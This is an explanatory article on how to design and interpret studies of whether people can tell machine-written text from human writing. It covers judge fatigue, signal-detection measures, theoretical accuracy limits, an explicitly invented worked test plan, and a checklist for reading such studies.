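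### Whether judges get tired

More texts per judge would make individual scores more precise, but tired judges may read less carefully. Loth and colleagues saw the decline after about 30 fragments, as participants increasingly rated fragments as fake. But participants rated "fake" and "machine-written" on separate sliders, and *Eroding the Truth-Default*, by the same researchers, reports that fatigue harmed the detection of fake news while the detection of AI text stayed "relatively stable". At least three-quarters of participants had stopped by the 22nd fragment, so the averages for early and late fragments come from different groups of people.

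Other studies found no clear fatigue. Tabach split each judge's session into thirds, and the judges chose the unwarned writer's text 45.9%, 45.7% and 46.0% of the time. But they averaged only eight pairs each, too few to tire most people. Across 14,789 judgments in the experiment by Shu and colleagues, accuracy showed no significant trend. The confidence interval ran from a loss of about one percentage point over 30 posts to a gain of about three. However, they fitted a straight line, which could miss a rise followed by a fall. Participants could also leave whenever they got bored.

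The evidence for a limit of 30 texts is therefore weak, and a limit for short posts would not suit long articles. An experimenter can measure fatigue by giving everyone the same number of texts in random order, then comparing d' between the first and last thirds. If d' falls, shorter sessions on several days are better than one long session.

### Skilled judges behind an average

Suppose that 95 judges guess and five are right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy is

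(95 × 50% + 5 × 95%) / 100 = 52.25%

If each person judged 30 texts, the 90% interval for the group's average accuracy would run from about 50% to 54%. The group would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin, even though five of its members can tell the texts apart almost perfectly. An equivalence test on the average supports a claim about typical readers but is weak evidence about the best ones.

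A histogram of individual scores would make the five skilled judges easy to spot. Someone who guesses has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting 24 or more out of 30 right, while nearly all the skilled judges would do so. With only 10 texts each, the skilled judges would be harder to identify, because about one of the 95 guessers would get at least nine right by luck.

Smaller differences in skill widen the histogram without producing a separate group. If everyone guesses on 30 texts, the scores have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the judges' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 11 points, that of the scores rises to about 14. Drawing the curve expected from pure guessing over the histogram makes the extra width easy to see. Plotting each judge's hit rate against their false-alarm rate also helps, because skilled judges appear well above the diagonal.

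Researchers can then retest everyone on new texts. If all the judges were guessing, their first and second scores would be unrelated. In the group with five skilled judges, the correlation would be about 0.55, and the same five people would score highest both times. If the judges' true accuracies varied by 11 points, the correlation would be about 0.6.

### Information in the text and its use by judges

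The texts may differ even if every judge is guessing. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, a language model trained for the task identified the source of 85.6% of the posts, while unaided people were right 50.2% of the time. The posts therefore contained plenty of information about their source that the readers weren't using.

Shu and colleagues trained a model to write hints, which were short lists of things to look for in each post, and rewarded it when a simulation of human readers predicted the right answer. The hints raised people's accuracy to 63.8%. They gave no explicit verdict, but 81% of those for machine posts pointed to features that people associate with AI, such as smooth or balanced phrasing. People could have followed the hint's tone without finding anything in the post themselves, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that they had become better readers.

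Zhao and colleagues designed their study to separate the information in a text from a judge's use of it. They used answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. All the answers fully explained what a character was thinking, so judges couldn't identify the source from mistakes in reasoning. They paired human answers with 119 answers by GPT-4 and, in a second series, 120 by GPT-5.

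Each of the 3,824 participants saw one pair and had to pick either the human answer or the AI answer, depending on the instruction. Four people judged each combination of pair, order and instruction, and the researchers ran the corresponding GPT model as a judge the same number of times. Because each person gave only one answer, the analysis didn't have to allow for correlation between answers from the same person, but nobody can tell from such data whether a few people were very good at the task.

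| Judge and task | GPT-4 answers, d' | GPT-5 answers, d' |
|---|---|---|
| People, pick the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, pick the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Same GPT model, pick the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| Same GPT model, pick the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

These values omit the √2 adjustment for pairs, so 0.77 and 0.27 correspond to about 65% and 55% correct. GPT-5's scores are close to the maximum the method allows. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from eight answers, and their correction for perfect scores capped it at about 2.56. GPT-5 was probably right about 90% of the time.

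The researchers measured the information in the answers by training a simple statistical classifier on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It picked out the human answer in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's answers were therefore somewhat closer to human writing, but still easy for the classifier to distinguish. People's performance fell much further than the classifier's.

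A second set of models predicted the judges' choices from the same features, to show which features the judges relied on. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and human judges correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many judges still relied on length and made little use of punctuation or typos. Frequent chatbot users did use them when asked to pick the AI answer, and were more accurate on that task, but not when asked to pick the human answer.

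Judges' explanations don't reliably show how they use these clues. GPT-5 said that greater detail and readability suggested AI, but it used both as signs of a human writer when making its choices. People described their own use of the clues more accurately, even though they used them less well.

Other GPT-5 text may be harder for the classifier to identify. The human answers were short replies that people typed in a study, and nobody told the model to imitate them. Typos would be a poor clue in essays that students had run through a spelling checker. But people's near-chance performance on these answers clearly came from how they read, since the same pairs contained enough information for 92.5% accuracy.

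### The most that any judge could achieve

If some texts could come from either a human or a machine, even the best possible judge will sometimes be wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains this limit using total variation distance, which measures how much two sources differ in how often they produce each text. The distance is 0 if each text is equally likely to come from either source, and 1 if the sources never produce the same text.

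Suppose that every text is messy, plain or tidy, and that a judge can see nothing else about it.

| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of machine texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Plain | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Tidy | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, or 0.4. The best a judge can do is to call messy texts human and tidy texts machine-written, and toss a coin for plain ones. This judge is right about 65% of the human texts and 75% of the machine texts, or 70% overall if the two are equally common. In general, with equal base rates,

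highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

This limit depends only on the texts, so training judges or paying them more cannot raise their accuracy above it. But Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that the distance grows toward 1 as a judge sees more independent texts from the same source, unless the human and machine sources are identical. In the example, the limit rises from 70% with one text to 78% with two and 83% with three. A reader who can't tell whether a single post is machine-generated may therefore be able to tell from several posts by the same account.

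The limit for pairs is higher. The best judge in the example would get 76% of them right.

Nobody can calculate the distance for real writing, because that would require knowing how likely people and models are to produce each possible text. Schnell adds that neither human nor machine writing has a single distribution, so each distance applies to one kind of human writing and one way of generating text.

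The formula also gives a minimum distance from a judge's accuracy. The trained model's 85.6% accuracy on the Reddit posts implies a distance of at least about 0.71, ignoring sampling error. Unaided readers scored 50.2%, which implies a minimum of only 0.004, so the distance could still be almost any value up to 1.

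## A worked test plan with numbers

The study in this section and all its results are invented. A company claims that nobody can tell its language model's short news features from journalists' work, and a university team wants to test this. Because the claim is about everyone, the team needs both ordinary news readers and people who know machine prose well.

### The plan

The team collects 200 features of about 300 words that newspapers printed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because later ones may be machine-written. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through an automatic detector. It flagged 9.1% as at least partly machine-written, including 5.2% that seemed entirely machine-written.

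For each feature, the model gets the headline, the length and a list of the facts, and writes its own version. Ten editors each write the prompt for 20 features, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt. The team always keeps the first output, as a website that publishes in bulk would.

A computer then draws 40 of the 200 stories for each judge and picks which version of each story the judge reads, with a 50% chance of either. The judge answers "human" or "machine", states the probability that a machine wrote the text, and says whether the text gives enough evidence to decide.

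| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| 200 human and 200 machine texts | In a large pool, a few easy texts can't decide the result. |
| 150 general readers, drawn at random from newspapers' subscriber lists | People who volunteer for a test of AI detection may be unusually good at it. |
| 20 experts who edit generated prose and got at least 34 of 40 separate texts right | Scoring them on new texts keeps lucky guesses in the screening out of the result. |
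| 40 texts each | This gives every judge a usable individual score in a little over an hour. |
| An independent coin toss for each text | Judges gain nothing by counting how often they have answered "machine". |
| Telling judges about the coin toss | Everyone starts from the same 50%, so c isn't mixed up with guesses about the share. |
| A probability for each text | It can reveal ability that a plain "human" or "machine" hides. |
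| A separate "Is this enough to decide?" | The team learns which texts judges would decline without losing their verdicts. |
| $20 flat pay plus a chance of a $20 prize | Nobody earns more by reading more texts, and the prize rewards careful, honest answers. |

Reading forty texts may tire some judges, so the team will compare d' in the first and last thirds of the session. The experts will work under supervision and without phones so they can't ask a chatbot.

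The judge's chance of winning the prize equals the quadratic score for one randomly drawn text, as in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. However, explaining this method in full can make judges less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that when participants had transparent information about these incentives, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the figures on the incentives. In the published version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) add that the false reports lean toward the middle of the scale. The team therefore tells judges that they have the best chance of winning if they state their honest probability, and shows them the formula afterward.

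### The decision rule

The team registers its rule before recruiting anyone, as medical researchers have learned to do. *STARD 2015*, a list of what every study of a diagnostic test should report, warns that a study without a specific hypothesis invites "spin" in its conclusions (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015).

Accuracy here is the average of the share of machine texts that judges call "machine" and the share of human texts that they call "human". The margin is five percentage points on either side of 50%. A judge with 55% accuracy gets one more text in 20 right than by guessing at random, which the team considers too little to be useful.

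| | Supports the claim | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **General readers** | The whole 90% interval lies between 45% and 55% | The whole interval lies above 55% or below 45% |
| **Experts** | No result can | The whole interval lies above 55% or below 45% |

A score far below 50% also counts against the claim, since it reveals a difference. Any other result is undecided. If either group's result counts against the claim, the claim that *nobody* can tell is false.

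The experts' results can refute the claim but can't support it, because there are too few experts. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 11 points, the interval around a group average of exactly 50% would extend about five points either way, slightly too wide to fit inside the margin. The group of 150 readers is large enough to support the claim. With the same standard deviation among readers, and one of 10 points among texts, the study has a 99% chance of showing equivalence if readers' true accuracy is 50%, and an 80% chance if it is 52%.

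### The results

| | General readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 6,000 | 800 |
| Hit rate | 56% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 53% | 91% |
| 90% interval for accuracy | 51.3–54.7% | 89–93% |
| d' | 0.15 | 2.69 |
| c | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| AUC from the stated probabilities | 0.54 | 0.97 |

For the readers, z(0.56) is 0.151 and z(0.50) is 0, so

d' = 0.151 − 0 ≈ 0.15

c = −(0.151 + 0)/2 ≈ −0.08

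For the experts, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.08) is −1.405, so

d' = 1.282 + 1.405 ≈ 2.69

c = −(1.282 − 1.405)/2 ≈ 0.06

The two groups therefore differ mainly in ability.

The readers' interval lies inside the margin, which supports the claim for general readers. It also lies entirely above 50%, so they probably have a slight ability to tell the texts apart, but it is too small to matter by the team's standard.

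The result was close, though. The readers' true accuracies varied by about 8 points, and if they had varied by the 11 points assumed in the plan, the interval would have reached 55.0%. The result also depended on the margin. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical reason for a particular margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. Here that would be about 3.5 points, which would have left the readers' result undecided. A team that chose its margin after seeing the data could therefore have reached either conclusion.

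The experts' whole interval is more than 30 points above the margin, so the company's claim is false.

The experts also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. They answered yes to "Is this enough to decide?" for 70% of the texts and were right about 96% of those, compared with 79% of the rest. If the study had let them decline to judge the rest and then excluded those texts, it would have reported 96% accuracy instead of 91%. The readers' answers to the same question barely predicted whether they were right. They said yes to 60% of the texts and were right about 54% of those, compared with 52% of the rest.

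### What an expert's accusation is worth

Suppose an editor asks one of these experts to check 1,000 features, and 5% are machine-written, close to the share of fully generated articles in the 2025 newspaper audit. The expert flags 45 of the 50 machine texts and 76 of the 950 human ones. The positive predictive value is

45 / (45 + 76) ≈ 37%

Nearly two in three accusations would be false. A general reader's accusation would barely raise the chance that a machine wrote the text, from 5% to 5.6%.

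The 37% is uncertain. The experts' false-alarm rate is based on about 400 judgments of human texts, and if its 95% interval runs from 5% to 12%, the predictive value could be anywhere from 49% down to 28%. The base rate also varies. In the audit, only 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 were even partly machine-written, and at that share the predictive value would be 16%. Both shares are a detector's estimates from 2025, so the editor would need newer figures. On the other hand, experts who knew that machine texts were rare would probably be less ready to call a text machine-written than they were in the test.

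An editor could also set a stricter cut-off. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compare detection programs by capping the false-alarm rate, for example at 0.5%, and measuring how much machine text each program still catches. If the two-curve model holds, experts with a d' of 2.69 who kept to that cap would catch about 54% of the machine texts, and at a 5% base rate about 85% of their accusations would be right. The study is too small to confirm this, because 0.5% of 400 judgments is only two false alarms.

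### Three headlines from the same data

The experts were right 91% of the time, and even the general readers did slightly better than chance, so the claim that "people can't tell AI news features from journalists' work" is unjustified.

The headline "Experts spot AI-written news with 91% accuracy" is true of the test, but the article has to mention that half the test's texts were machine-written. Otherwise an editor may think that when the experts call a text machine-written, they would be right 91% of the time, when the figure at a typical newspaper could be 37%.

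The claim **"Readers do little better than a coin toss at spotting AI news features"** is justified because it specifies the group, and the interval and margin support "little better."

Real headlines can also go wrong by reporting an answer to a different question. The headline of dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), for example, needs a detection result to support it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,682 people read six stories and rated their quality and how engaging they were. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written each one. Such ratings show what readers like, and a reader may recognize a machine-written story at once and still prefer it. Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026), apparently about the same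 experiment, also says that readers struggled to tell the stories apart, but its headline reports only the ratings.

The invented team should publish this sentence:

A coin toss decided whether general readers were given a journalist's feature or the model's. The 150 readers were right 53% of the time (90% interval 51.3–54.7%), which is within the five-point margin we had set for "no better than chance in practice". But 20 screened experts judged 90% of the model's features and 8% of the journalists' to be machine-written, so the claim that nobody can tell the two apart is false.

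### A checklist for reading another team's result

According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using QUADAS-3, a 2026 tool for assessing studies of medical diagnostic tests, describe the ideal trial before they look for flaws, and then judge each accuracy figure separately. Both steps suit detection studies too. For instance, the 87.6% accuracy reported by Wang and colleagues is an average across tasks on which guessing would score 50%, 33% or 25%, so the figures for single datasets are easier to interpret.

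| Question | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|
| Whom does the conclusion cover? | It says "humans", but the judges were a few students or a panel of specialists. |
| Did judges have to say who wrote the text? | They rated quality or trust, and the researchers inferred the rest. |
| How do the researchers know that people wrote the human texts? | The texts come from the recent web, with no record of how anyone wrote them. |
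| How did they produce and choose the machine texts? | The paper gives no prompt or model version, or somebody picked the best outputs without saying so. |
| Could judges sort the texts without reading them? | One kind is longer, has different formatting or opens with a chatbot's greeting. |
| What would guessing score on this task? | The paper compares percentages from pairs with percentages from single texts. |
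| What share of the texts was machine-written, and what did judges know about it? | Nearly all the texts were of one kind, or the paper doesn't give the share. |
| How did the experts qualify? | Their reported scores come from the same texts that selected them. |
| Did judges have a reason to read carefully, and no easy way to cheat? | They spent seconds on each text, or worked online for an accuracy bonus with no check for chatbot use. |
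| Does the paper give both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate? | It gives only accuracy, or judges saw only machine texts. |
| What happened to "cannot tell" and missing answers? | They vanish from the totals, or the paper doesn't count them separately for human and machine texts. |
| Are there enough people and enough texts? | The margin of error treats thousands of answers from a few judges, or about a few texts, as independent. |
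| Does "no difference" rest on a margin? | The only evidence is a p-value above 0.05. |
| Did the team fix its rules before seeing the data? | The margin, exclusions or cut-off first appear alongside the results. |
| If the result could lead to accusations, how many would be false? | The paper offers accuracy on an even test as the chance that an accused writer is guilty. |
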